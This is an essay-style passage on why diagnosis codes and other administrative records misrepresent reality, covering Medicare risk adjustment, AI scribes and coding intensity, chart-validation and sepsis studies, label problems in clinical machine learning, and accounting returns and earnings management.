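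The CMS figure is calculated as if insurers would not have responded to the new formula, so Adler and colleagues think it probably overstates what the reform will achieve. Ippolito said on the podcast Health Affairs This Week (2026) that insurers adapt every time the rules change. MedPAC's projection doesn't fully account for these responses either, since it uses only one year of data under version 28 and extends a trend measured under the old formula.

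Buck (2026) wrote the memo *MedPAC* for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage. Buck contrasts the 1.5 to 2% with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10% and concludes that MedPAC's method has major flaws. But the 10% was for the old formula, and according to Health Affairs Forefront, CMS also arrived at 10% for 2022 under that formula. CMS has an interest in a low figure, because it suggests that the agency's reform worked. MedPAC has no money at stake, although it has argued for years that Medicare pays Medicare Advantage insurers too much.

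MedPAC calculated the 2024 scores under both formulas, using the same people and records, and found a coding difference of about 18% with the old formula and 9% with Version 28. Version 28 removed half of the distortion by leaving out the codes that insurers inflate most and limiting the weight of some others. Developers who train models on diagnosis codes could do something similar without estimating s and f for every disease, although they would lose whatever information those codes carry about illness.

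### English general practice

Payment can also affect how often a condition reappears in a patient's record. General practices in England are paid mostly by the number of patients on their lists, but about 10% of their money comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays them for meeting targets such as regular reviews of certain chronic conditions. *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records* (Beaney, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) followed 3.1 million patients with 7.7 million newly diagnosed conditions. After the first diagnosis, doctors coded conditions in the framework an average of 1.03 times a year and other conditions 0.32 times.

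This evidence about incentives is weaker than Dafny's because it doesn't cover the period before the payments began. The scheme covers conditions that need regular attention, such as diabetes, and doctors might record these more often anyway. The payments may also lead to more reviews, in which case the extra codes describe real care.

Differences between practices are harder to attribute to illness. Some practices coded much more often than others, and patients' age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood did not explain the variation. Practices that often coded the conditions in the scheme also tended to code other conditions often (the correlation was 0.88), which suggests a general habit of record-keeping. Beaney and colleagues warn that models trained on sequences of codes may learn such habits. A model that uses only the first record of each disease, as the main version of Zhu and colleagues'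 Massachusetts model does, avoids the problem of repeated codes, but it would still be affected if payment influenced whether a doctor recorded the disease at all.

### AI note-taking tools

American clinics are starting to use AI scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the doctor to check. Other tools suggest or assign billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. GAO also found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and considers their effect on health spending uncertain.

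Doctors bill office visits at different levels according to their complexity or length. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by Trilliant Health, an analytics company whose customers include health systems, examined claims from six large systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose at all six, by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 13 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

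These figures can't show that the scribes were responsible, because Trilliant Health had no comparison group of systems without them. The period starts well before most clinics had the tools, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Trilliant Health's earlier analysis of physician offices in general also found a shift to higher levels between 2018 and 2023. Trilliant Health thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation. It argues that doctors used to bill too little, because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution, and that fuller notes now justify the higher level.

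Blue Cross insurers interpret the trend very differently. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes claims for tens of thousands of maternity admissions. The share of women with a code for acute anaemia from blood loss rose from 3% in 2022 to 15% in early 2025 at the hospitals where that diagnosis grew fastest, while the share who had a transfusion rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. At the other hospitals, the share with the code rose from 5% to 7%, and the share who had a transfusion rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. The association estimates that AI coding tools may account for $663 million of its members' spending on hospital stays, and that more aggressive coding may account for at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending.

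Many women with anaemia after childbirth need only iron, so the large gap between codes and transfusions doesn't show that the codes are false. The association also selected hospitals whose coding had grown quickly, which guarantees a large increase in that group. The national estimates include hospitals identified only by a billing pattern that matched that of known AI users. Blue Cross insurers pay these bills, so they benefit if the extra codes look unjustified. Their position on coding is also awkward because the association backed a consultancy's report that disputed MedPAC's work on overpayments to insurers.

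Peer-reviewed research has found smaller effects. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) summarises a study of 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. Physicians who used a scribe billed 1.81 more units of work per week than colleagues who didn't, worth about $3,044 a year for each physician. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week. The increase per visit was only 0.04 units, and insurers did not reject more of the claims. The researchers could not determine whether the extra units came from more services, more accurate coding or exaggeration.

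DHI also reports two larger figures from a policy brief by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Harvard. Clinicians with a scribe at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit, and at Texas Oncology the number of documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. According to the brief, the additional conditions are often details that clinicians used to leave out. If so, the scribes are mostly raising s, and the newer records are more accurate than the older ones.

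### Automatic downcoding

In October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many mid-level and high-level visit claims by one level, unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. The policy brief describes the result as a coding arms race, in which clinics record more and insurers pay less for what the clinics record.

The American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals, objects that insurers often make these cuts without reading the medical record. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the allegations of upcoding unsubstantiated. It says that AI makes coding more accurate, that coding guidelines have changed, and that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It also accuses insurers of describing their members as sick when Medicare is paying the insurer and as healthy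 when the insurer has to pay a hospital.

The charge of inconsistency seems fair, but part of the association's evidence is circular. To show that patients are sicker, it cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, the average payment weight of hospitals' diagnosis-related groups. Those groups depend on the codes, so more intensive coding would raise the index even if patients were no sicker. Death rates or laboratory results would be better evidence.

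Downcoding can also change the recorded level of a visit after the doctor submits the claim. If a doctor bills a visit at level 4 and the insurer pays for level 3, a dataset of submitted claims will contain a 4 and a dataset of paid claims may contain a 3. A model trained on paid claims could then learn that visits became simpler in October 2025, even though only one insurer's policy had changed.

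### Models trained across a change in coding

The Blue Cross figures show what a model would face. Trained on 2022 claims from the hospitals with the fastest growth, it would predict the anaemia code for about 3% of women, and by 2025 it would be wrong by a factor of five. Trained on both years, it could fit the codes well by using the date, or anything that changed along with it, such as the length of the diagnosis list. But it still could not tell which of these two explanations was true:

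| Per 1,000 women | If hospitals used to miss cases | If hospitals now add false codes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemic in both years | 150 | 30 |
| Coded in 2022 | 30, all correct | 30, all correct |
| Coded in 2025 | 150, all correct | 150, of which 120 false |

If hospitals used to miss cases, s has risen from 20% to 100%. If they now add false codes, f has risen from zero to 12.4%. The codes are the same in both columns, and would be the same for any mixture of the two explanations. A blood test for haemoglobin would settle most cases, but the result is usually in the hospital's records, not the claim. A medical event model that receives laboratory values may therefore be able to distinguish the explanations, whereas a model trained on claims has little evidence besides the transfusions.

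Comparisons between hospitals would also be less reliable. In early 2025 a woman at one of the fast-growing hospitals was about twice as likely to have the code as a woman elsewhere (15% against 7%). A model that could identify the hospital would therefore rank her as higher risk, even though transfusions were slightly less common at those hospitals. The earlier example of two hospitals with different coding showed the same kind of reversal, but these figures come from real claims.

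Coding changes can distort a model's predictions even when the outcome is as unambiguous as death. Suppose 300 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a complication code and 10% of them die, compared with 2% of the other 700. A model trained on these records learns those two rates. Payment for complications then rises, and the hospital adds the code to 200 patients whose risk of death is 2%. The model now predicts 60 deaths, 50 among the 500 coded patients and 10 among the rest. The actual number of deaths is still 44, so the hospital appears to have prevented 16 deaths when it has changed only its coding.

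As supporters of the second view would expect, a model that uses many kinds of entry has some protection against this. MedPAC describes a study of patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years, but their use of care did not increase, and neither did scores based on their prescriptions. A model with access to prescriptions could learn that a new diagnosis at such a practice is weaker evidence of the patient's health than the same diagnosis elsewhere.

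## How billing codes compare with patient charts

A code can be wrong even when nobody gains from the error. A doctor may leave an old heart attack out of the discharge summary, or a clinic may bill for a suspected condition that a scan later rules out. The three views differ on how much such errors matter. Researchers usually measure these errors by comparing codes with patients' charts.

### How a chart comparison works

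Researchers first pick some patients with the code and some without it, preferably at random. *A diagnostic accuracy study validating cardiovascular ICD-9-CM codes in healthcare administrative databases*, from the Italian region of Umbria, included 382 patients whose main discharge code was for a heart attack, heart failure or atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and 76 patients without such a code. Trained reviewers then read all 458 charts and decided who had the disease. Ideally, reviewers don't see the codes, because someone who knows that a patient has a heart failure code may look harder for heart failure.

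The charts of patients without the code show how many cases the codes missed, as in the Duke breast cancer study.

Many comparisons also report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the hypothetical group of 1,000 people before the payment change, code and illness agree for 942 people, of whom 60 are ill and coded and 882 are well and uncoded. Assigning the same 78 codes at random would produce agreement for about 838. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (94.2 − 83.8) / (100 − 83.8) = 0.64, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. O'Malley and colleagues recommend kappa for comparing experts' diagnoses when nobody knows the true answer. Sensitivity and positive predictive value, by contrast, treat one of the two sources as the truth.

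### Conditions that claims miss

*Discordance of databases designed for claims payment versus clinical information systems* (Jollis, Ancukiewicz and colleagues, 1993) compared insurance claims for 12,937 patients with a clinical database that the hospital kept at the time of treatment. All the patients had come to this referral hospital between 1985 and 1990 for cardiac catheterisation because their doctors suspected narrowed heart arteries.

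For 12 conditions that affect a heart patient's outlook, kappa ranged from 0.83 for diabetes to 0.09 for unstable angina (chest pain that is new or getting worse). The claims missed more than half of the patients with each of these:

- heart failure, a leaking mitral valve or an old heart attack
- angina or unstable angina
- disease of the arteries supplying the brain or the limbs
- high cholesterol or tobacco use.

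An old heart attack or a smoking habit may have gone uncoded because nobody treated it during the stay. Swiss hospitals likewise need to code only the diseases that affect inpatient treatment, according to *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach*. Missing codes for unstable angina are harder to explain, since it could easily be the reason for admission. Perhaps coders recorded the narrowed arteries but not the pain they caused.

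Jollis and colleagues concluded that claims were less useful than clinical data for comparing hospitals' death rates. If claims omit heart failure, the patients who died at a hospital that treats many people with the condition will appear healthier than they were. The study's data are old and come from one hospital, so the exact figures may not apply today.

### Suspected diagnoses that stay in the record

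The hernia study mentioned earlier found the opposite error, with images confirming only 36% of the coded hernias. According to UCLA Health's *Reliance on administrative billing codes to track medical conditions*, the researchers searched the records of 1.36 million patients and found 41,700 with a hernia code, but had images for only 28,600 of them. The confirmed share was 44% for ventral hernias (in the front of the abdomen), 34% for diaphragmatic hernias and 32% for inguinal hernias (in the groin).

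Suppose a man sees his doctor about a lump in his groin. The doctor suspects a hernia, orders a scan, and bills the visit under a hernia code. The scan shows no hernia, but the visit still took place and the clinic has already billed for it, so nobody has much reason to change the code. A researcher who later searches the billing records for hernia patients will count him as one.

The 36% may be too low for all coded patients. A doctor who can feel an obvious hernia may not order a scan, so the 13,100 patients without images may have included a higher share of true cases. But even if all of them had a hernia, the codes would have been right for only 56% of the 41,700. A scan can also miss hernias that bulge only when the patient strains. The study checked only patients with a code, so it doesn't show how many hernias went uncoded.

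### Sepsis in claims and in clinical data

Billing codes can give a false trend, as with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. American claims suggested that sepsis was becoming much more common and less deadly. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, checked this against clinical data from 7.8 million adult stays at the same hospitals between 2009 and 2014.

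Their clinical criteria, which did not depend on diagnosis codes, generally required a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics, and signs of organ failure at about the same time, such as starting on a ventilator or a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. The researchers compared these criteria with two ways of using codes. One counted only patients with explicit codes for severe sepsis or septic shock. The other also counted anyone with both an infection code and an organ failure code.

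To test all three methods, physicians read 510 randomly chosen charts without knowing the patients' codes or whether they had met the clinical criteria.

| | Explicit codes | Explicit or combined codes | Clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in sepsis rate | +10.3% | +7.3% | +0.6% |
| Yearly change in hospital death rate | −7.0% | −6.6% | −3.3% |
| Sensitivity | 32.3% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
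| Positive predictive value | 75.2% | 31.0% | 70.4% |

Over five years, a rise of 10.3% a year comes to 63%, while 0.6% a year comes to 3%. Part of the difference came from better coding of the same kind of patient. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with an explicit code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. That is only about a fifth more, so hospitals must also have given the code to more patients who did not meet the criteria. Rhee and colleagues think doctors had become better at recognising sepsis, including milder cases. This would also explain much of the apparent fall in deaths, because adding patients who are unlikely to die lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

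Changes in medical practice can also distort trends in clinical data. More patients were leaving hospital for hospice care, so some deaths no longer appeared in the hospital figures. When the researchers counted deaths and hospice discharges together, the improvement under the clinical criteria was no longer statistically significant. They also left blood lactate, a common sign of sepsis, out of the trend analysis because doctors were testing for it more often. With lactate included, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year.

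Codes can show the opposite trend from clinical criteria. In *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, clinical criteria showed sepsis rising by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018, while two code-based methods showed it falling by 2.9% and 4.0% a year. An analyst who assumed that codes overstate the growth in sepsis, as they had in the United States, would have adjusted the Hong Kong figures in the wrong direction.

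Such drift may also affect models. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that two models trained on discharge codes, one for sepsis and one for delirium, predicted risk less accurately over time. The researchers suspect that coding had changed, because a third model, trained on a laboratory definition of kidney injury, behaved differently. They did not test this explanation.

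### Code-based and laboratory-based labels

For some conditions, developers can take the label from a test result instead of a code. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, labelled the same hospital admissions both ways for seven conditions, including anaemia and acute kidney injury. They used children's admissions in Toronto and at Stanford, and adult admissions at Stanford. Judged against the laboratory results, the codes had an average sensitivity of 20.3% and a false-coding rate of 1.6%. Average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.21.

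The two groups of children were similar in age, sex and length of stay, but the hospitals coded them very differently. The table shows the share of admissions with at least a moderately abnormal result, and the share with a matching code.

| Condition | Test, Toronto | Test, Stanford | Code, Toronto | Code, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low neutrophils (a white blood cell) | 5.6% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
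| High potassium | 3.3% | 4.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low platelets | 7.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Anaemia | 28.7% | 38.3% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Low neutrophil counts were more common in Toronto, but the billing code for them was more than twice as common at Stanford. A model trained on both hospitals' codes could therefore rank the hospitals' risk in the wrong order, as in the earlier two-hospital examples.

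Some codes are missing for good reason, as when a doctor sees a slightly low sodium level and reasonably decides that it isn't worth a diagnosis. Toronto also ran fewer tests per day, so its laboratory labels may have missed some cases. Neither seems likely to explain why Stanford used the low-platelet code nearly 30 times as often.

*ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning* (Whitlock, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) found even less overlap in All of Us, an American research database of volunteers' health records. For Valley fever, a fungal infection, 811 patients had the code and 619 had a positive blood test, but only 24 had both. For heart attacks, 14,875 patients had the code, 23,598 had a high troponin result and 6,531 had both. Whitlock and colleagues conclude that projects trained on such codes "are likely predicting billing labels, not diagnosis".

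Kidney failure and severe infection can also raise troponin, so many patients with a high result had probably not had a heart attack. This makes the comparison weaker evidence against the heart attack code. The choice of label would still change which patients a model learned from. Women made up 42% of the patients with the heart attack code and 56% of those with a high troponin result. We can't tell from the two labels alone whether doctors missed heart attacks in some of these women or the women had high results for other reasons.

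Researchers can add further errors when they turn codes into labels, even if the codes are correct. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) examines a public dataset whose makers assigned labels by searching the titles of diagnosis codes for keywords. Only 11.1% of the patients labelled as having tuberculosis had a tuberculosis diagnosis. The others had codes for a skin-test reaction or a history of the disease. The most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture. Only 36% of the X-rays had labels from the admission when they were taken.

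### Scoring a model against a different label

Guo and Whitlock and their colleagues didn't train any models, so their results don't show what happens when developers train a model on one label and score it on another. Random coding errors make a model look worse than it is. In the earlier example, the model's AUC was 0.90 for the illness but 0.79 against codes. But coding errors can also make a model look better than it is if hospitals mostly code the obvious cases.

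Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are ill, 30 of them severely. A model ranks the severe cases above 98% of the well people but the 70 mild cases above only 80% of them, so its AUC for the illness is 0.85. If the hospital codes only the severe cases, developers who test the model against the codes will count the mild cases as healthy. If the model ranks a severe case above a mild one 90% of the time, its AUC against the codes will be 0.97. The model seems excellent because the test no longer checks whether it ranks mild cases above well people.

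Sepsis models may score higher when billing codes define who had sepsis. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* pools results from many studies and reports an average AUC of 0.93 for models that used code-based definitions, higher than for models that used other definitions. The studies tested different models on different patients, so the definition may not be the reason for the gap.

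The first version of Epic's sepsis model was less accurate in outside studies than in the company's own tests. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but those studies averaged 0.65, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) attributes at least part of the drop to a more careful definition of sepsis in the new data. A second version did better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, although many of its alerts were still false. By then, Epic had adopted a clinical definition, but it had also changed the type of model and begun training it on each health system's own patients.

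In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the definition by testing one model against three definitions of sepsis. They trained the model's second version on a standard research definition and ran it on 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston. Its AUC was 0.89 for that definition, 0.94 for one based on Medicare's quality rules and 0.85 for one designed for public health surveillance. The model scored higher on the Medicare definition than on the one it was trained on, so a high score under a new definition doesn't show that the model learned the right thing. All three definitions were clinical, and billing codes would presumably add to the differences.

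Models can also be more accurate than the labels they learn from. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) describes a model trained to read head scans using labels based on diagnosis codes and medications. A radiologist checked a sample and found that the labels had missed many cases of three conditions, including extradural haemorrhage, a bleed between the skull and the brain's outer covering. The model still detected extradural haemorrhage very well in an outside dataset with carefully checked labels. The researchers could not find similar data for the other two conditions.

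This is what the second view predicts when labels miss many cases but include few false positives. Using a scan as the model's input probably helped, because a scan shows the bleed directly and contains few signs of how thoroughly a hospital codes. A medical event model lacks that advantage because its inputs include past codes.

A model that reads notes can also find problems that coders missed. *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention* (2020) trained one on codes, then examined its 50 most confident predictions of problems that had not been coded. The patient did have the problem in 37 of these cases, but scoring against the codes counted all 37 predictions as mistakes. Less confident predictions would probably have been correct less often.

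*Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes* describes a model trained on chart data to predict groups of diagnosis codes. The researchers used either the predicted codes or the original ones to forecast hospitalisation and death within 90 days. The predicted codes gave better forecasts with every method the researchers tried. These codes may have filled in missing diagnoses, but may also have carried over other information from the chart, such as how ill the patient was.

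Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) show in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* that when laboratory measurements define a disease label, a model that receives those measurements as inputs will reconstruct the definition. For example, if kidney injury is defined as a doubling of creatinine, a model that receives both creatinine values only has to compare them. It will score perfectly in testing but fail on a patient whose creatinine nobody has measured.

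Even correct codes cause a similar problem when developers use them as inputs. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted death in hospital using only the codes from the same stay, with an AUC of 0.976. The strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, so the prediction would come too late for doctors to use. A code for a superficial eye injury was also among the most useful inputs to one of their models, perhaps because doctors have time to document minor injuries only when a patient is stable. Of 92 published models that predicted events within a hospital stay, 37 used codes from that stay.

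### Errors in the charts

Charts are also an imperfect standard. O'Malley and colleagues cite research in which standardised patients, who are trained to present a particular illness, visited doctors. Because the researchers knew what each visitor had presented, they could check the medical records, which they found could not be considered a gold standard. O'Malley and colleagues also cite a study of 1,829 records in which omissions accounted for more than 40% of physicians' errors.

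Two charts for the same patient can disagree. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* compared hospital and primary care records in Madrid for 223 cases with a drug allergy noted somewhere. Both systems listed an allergy in only 88 cases, and in 12 of those they named entirely different drugs. Agreement was worse than chance (kappa −0.25), partly because the sample had almost no cases where both systems listed nothing. A reviewer who read only the primary care record would have missed 99 of the 223 allergies.

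Electronic records also make it easy to copy yesterday's note into today's. If a doctor writes "possible pneumonia" on Monday and nobody deletes it after a clear scan on Tuesday, the words may still be there on Friday. A human reviewer may notice that the wording never changes, but a language model could treat one doctor's suspicion as the repeated judgement of several.

Templates can create a different error by filling in normal findings for parts of the body that nobody examined. Until 2021, American payment rules encouraged this by basing the level at which a doctor could bill an office visit partly on how much history and examination the note documented. Wording added to support a diagnosis code can put the same mistake in both the chart and the claim.

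Even careful chart reviewers depend on what the treating doctors wrote. In the sepsis study, reviewers could count an infection as possible if the notes showed that the medical team had presumed one, treated it and found no other cause. Rhee and colleagues acknowledge that sepsis has no true gold standard.

### Where codes can be trusted

O'Malley and colleagues expect codes to be most accurate when a disease has a clear definition and observable signs, a well-qualified doctor documents it, and an experienced coder sees the whole record. A heart attack that brings someone to hospital usually meets these conditions. *Validation of Acute Myocardial Infarction Cases* reports a positive predictive value of 93% at a Taiwanese medical centre when the heart attack was the main discharge diagnosis, and 88% when secondary diagnoses were also counted. Most of the earlier studies it cites, from the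 United States and Canada, found values of 94% to 97%. Whitlock and colleagues accepted a heart attack code from any visit, which may partly explain why their codes matched the laboratory results poorly.

Results can still vary for the same disease. *Major adverse cardiovascular event definitions used in observational analysis of administrative databases* cites a study of Medicare data that found a value of only 67% for heart attacks. It also gives values of 84% to 100% for heart failure, although the claims that Jollis and colleagues examined missed more than half of heart failure patients. A code can therefore be good evidence that a patient has heart failure, but a missing code is weak evidence that the patient doesn't. This makes the codes suitable for finding patients to study, but not for counting how many people have the disease.

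Billing codes tend to match patient charts less well for conditions that doctors diagnose less directly. *Utility of medical record diagnostic codes to ascertain attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* concluded that codes could identify children with ADHD, with some errors, but not those with learning disabilities. Medical records don't reliably include learning disabilities, possibly because schools identify many of them.

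Codes are also better at showing that someone has had a disease than at showing when it began. For example, a code from a follow-up visit can look much like a code from the day of the stroke. In *Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning for Identifying Incident Stroke*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2021) used records of patients with atrial fibrillation, which makes strokes more likely. Reviewers confirmed a new stroke in only 740 of the 1,773 patients with a stroke-related code. In the group's earlier work, a method using codes and terms from the notes was right 88.7% of the time about whether a patient had ever had a stroke, but only 60.6% of the time about a new one.

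Other evidence from the record can narrow this gap. In *Towards phenotyping stroke*, Ni, Alwell and colleagues (2018) trained models on detailed chart data from 8,131 hospital stays that stroke physicians had judged. The best model had a positive predictive value of 93.8% and a sensitivity of 92.8%. The models beat a rule based on codes on every measure, but research nurses first had to extract the data from the charts. Zhao and colleagues found an improvement that took less work. Adding procedure codes to diagnosis codes and terms from the notes raised the precision of their best model from 85.6% to 92.0%, probably because a new stroke usually leads to a brain scan and treatment, while an old one often does not.

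## How company accounts differ from the economics of the firm

Hospitals write diagnosis codes largely for insurers, and firms prepare accounts for shareholders, lenders and tax authorities. Accounts therefore offer a test of whether the medical findings apply to administrative records in general. Accounts can also mislead when they contain no errors or manipulation, because profit calculated under accounting rules doesn't measure the return on an investment.

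### A machine that earns 10%

Suppose a firm buys a machine for 100 that brings in 57.62 at the end of each of the next two years and is then worthless. Its economic return is the interest rate at which the two payments together are worth today what the machine cost. At 10%, the first payment is worth 57.62 / 1.10 = 52.38 today and the second is worth 57.62 / 1.21 = 47.62. These add up to 100, so the machine earns 10% a year.

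Accounts have to show a profit for each year, so the accountant must decide how much of the machine's cost of 100 to charge against each year's income. This charge is called depreciation. The straight-line method charges 50 a year, which leaves a profit of 7.62 each year. The accounting return is the profit divided by the machine's recorded value at the start of the year. That value is 100 in the first year and 50 in the second, so the firm reports a return of 7.6% and then 15.2%.

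| Depreciation method | Charge, year 1 | Charge, year 2 | Return, year 1 | Return, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 50.00 | 50.00 | 7.6% | 15.2% |
| Sum of the years' digits (larger charges early on) | 66.67 | 33.33 | −9.0% | 72.9% |
| Actual fall in the machine's value | 47.62 | 52.38 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Only the last method gives the right answer, and it requires knowing in advance what the machine will earn. But total profit over the two years is 15.24 under all three, because the firm paid out 100 and took in 115.24. Depreciation only moves profit between years, so understating it in one year means overstating it in another. Errors in diagnosis codes don't cancel in this way, since a missed heart failure code isn't offset by an extra one later.

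Most firms own machines of different ages, which evens out much of the error. A firm that buys one of these machines every year reports a 10.2% return under the straight-line method. A firm that buys 50% more machines each year reports 9.5%, and one that halves its purchases each year reports 11.4%. A model that compared these firms by their accounts would rank the shrinking one as most profitable, although all three earn 10%.

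### Accounting returns and monopoly profits

Economists used to compare accounting returns across industries to find out whether firms with few competitors made monopoly profits. In *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits*, Fisher and McGowan (1983) argued that accounting returns cannot be used to tell which firms are more profitable in the economic sense, let alone which are monopolies. They proved that accounting and economic returns are equal if a firm grows at exactly its rate of return, for example if a firm with a 10% return grows by 10% a year. Otherwise the gap depends on growth, the depreciation method and how long investments take to pay off. In one of their examples, a firm with an economic return of 15% reported an accounting return of 25.9%.

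Long and Ravenscraft (1983) replied in *The Usefulness of Accounting Profit Data* that such examples were untypical. Both were economists at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority that collected profit data from firms. They pointed out that Fisher and McGowan had taken 15% as a typical return on assets, but that was the return on shareholders' equity. The return on assets was 7.8%. Most of the examples also used sum-of-the-years'-digits depreciation, which covered only about 9% of assets in a 1975 survey of 472 large manufacturers, while straight-line depreciation covered about 80%. With a true return of 7.8% and straight-line depreciation, the largest error in the main example was 1.8 percentage points when returns were measured on start-of-year assets.

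Long and Ravenscraft's best evidence from real firms was a 1971 study by Thomas Stauffer, who estimated economic returns in nine industries where he expected large errors. The correlation with accounting returns was 0.79, so accounting returns explained about 62% of the variation in economic returns. Long and Ravenscraft presumed the correlation would be higher across all industries. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and nine industries is a small sample.

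The two sides also disagreed about whether the errors were random. Long and Ravenscraft argued that random errors would only make the link between market concentration and profit harder to detect, so any link that still appeared was probably real. They re-ran one analysis of 3,014 business lines with depreciation left out of the profit figures. Five of the 23 factors they examined gained or lost statistical significance, but they did not find that concentration was one of them. Fisher (1987) answered that the errors were likely to be systematically related to the factors economists were studying. Elmendorf, in *Accounting Rates Of Return As Proxies For The Economic Rate Of Return*, later found support for the critics by using Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets, as a stand-in for the economic return. But Tobin's q is also an imperfect standard, because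 share prices reflect investors' expectations about the future as well as a firm's current earnings.

Fisher and McGowan showed that nobody can work out a firm's economic return from its accounting return without knowing when its investments pay off. Their broader claim doesn't follow, because they showed only that the error can be large, not that it usually is. Long and Ravenscraft made a good case that accounting returns were informative on average in American manufacturing in the 1970s. Their argument that companies would not spend millions on worthless data is weaker, because a bank may buy accounts to help predict who will default, whether or not the reported returns match the economic ones.

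Errors in company accounts matter most when they differ between the firms being compared, as with the sensitivity and false-coding rate of a diagnosis code. Research spending often makes them differ. Cragg, Hutchings and colleagues (2023), consultants who work on competition lawsuits, explain that an American firm that develops a technology itself must deduct the cost from profit immediately, while a firm that buys the technology by taking over another company records an asset. If the 100 in the machine example had been spent on research, the firm would have reported a loss of 100, then two years of profit with no recorded asset to compare it with.

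Cragg and colleagues recommend treating the research as an investment and spreading its cost over its useful life. This applies the third view's approach to accounts. It requires knowing which rule caused the distortion and assuming how long research stays useful.

### Too few small losses

Managers can also choose estimates or time transactions to reach a particular profit figure. This is called earnings management, and much of it is legal. The firm that sold $50,000 worth of pumps had set aside $2,000 because it expected 4% of them to come back. Suppose this left it heading for a loss of $1,000 that year. If it lowered its estimate to 1%, it would set aside only $500 and report a profit of $500. If 4% of the pumps did come back, the extra $1,500 would reduce the following year's profit.

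The best-known evidence that firms manage their earnings to avoid reporting losses comes from Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*. They divided American firms' annual earnings by market value and counted how many firms fell into each narrow band. Without manipulation, the counts should change smoothly from one band to the next. Instead, there were far fewer firms just below zero than the neighbouring bands suggested, and more just above it. Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30% to 44% of firms heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit.

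Durtschi and Easton argued in *Earnings Management?* (2005) that dividing earnings by market value could produce this gap. Suppose one firm earns 5 cents per share and its shares cost $20, while another loses 5 cents per share and its shares cost $5, because investors pay less for firms that lose money. The first firm's earnings are 0.25% of its market value, which puts it in the half-point-wide band just above zero. The second firm's loss is 1% of its market value, which is too large for the band just below zero. When Durtschi and Easton plotted earnings per share without dividing by price, the break at zero disappeared. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2007) proposed that tax explains part of the gap, because it pulls the earnings of profitable firms towards zero more than those of loss-making firms.

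Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied that neither the scaling nor the choice of firms accounts for the gap. In the same year, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson reported that the gap had vanished after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on American companies' accounts. Firms that lose money still have lower share prices and still pay less tax, so this timing fits earnings management better than the other explanations. But the estimate of 30% to 44% depends on what the counts would have been without manipulation, which nobody can observe. A model given only the total can't distinguish a firm that managed its earnings to report a tiny profit from one that actually made a tiny profit.

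### How false accounts come to light

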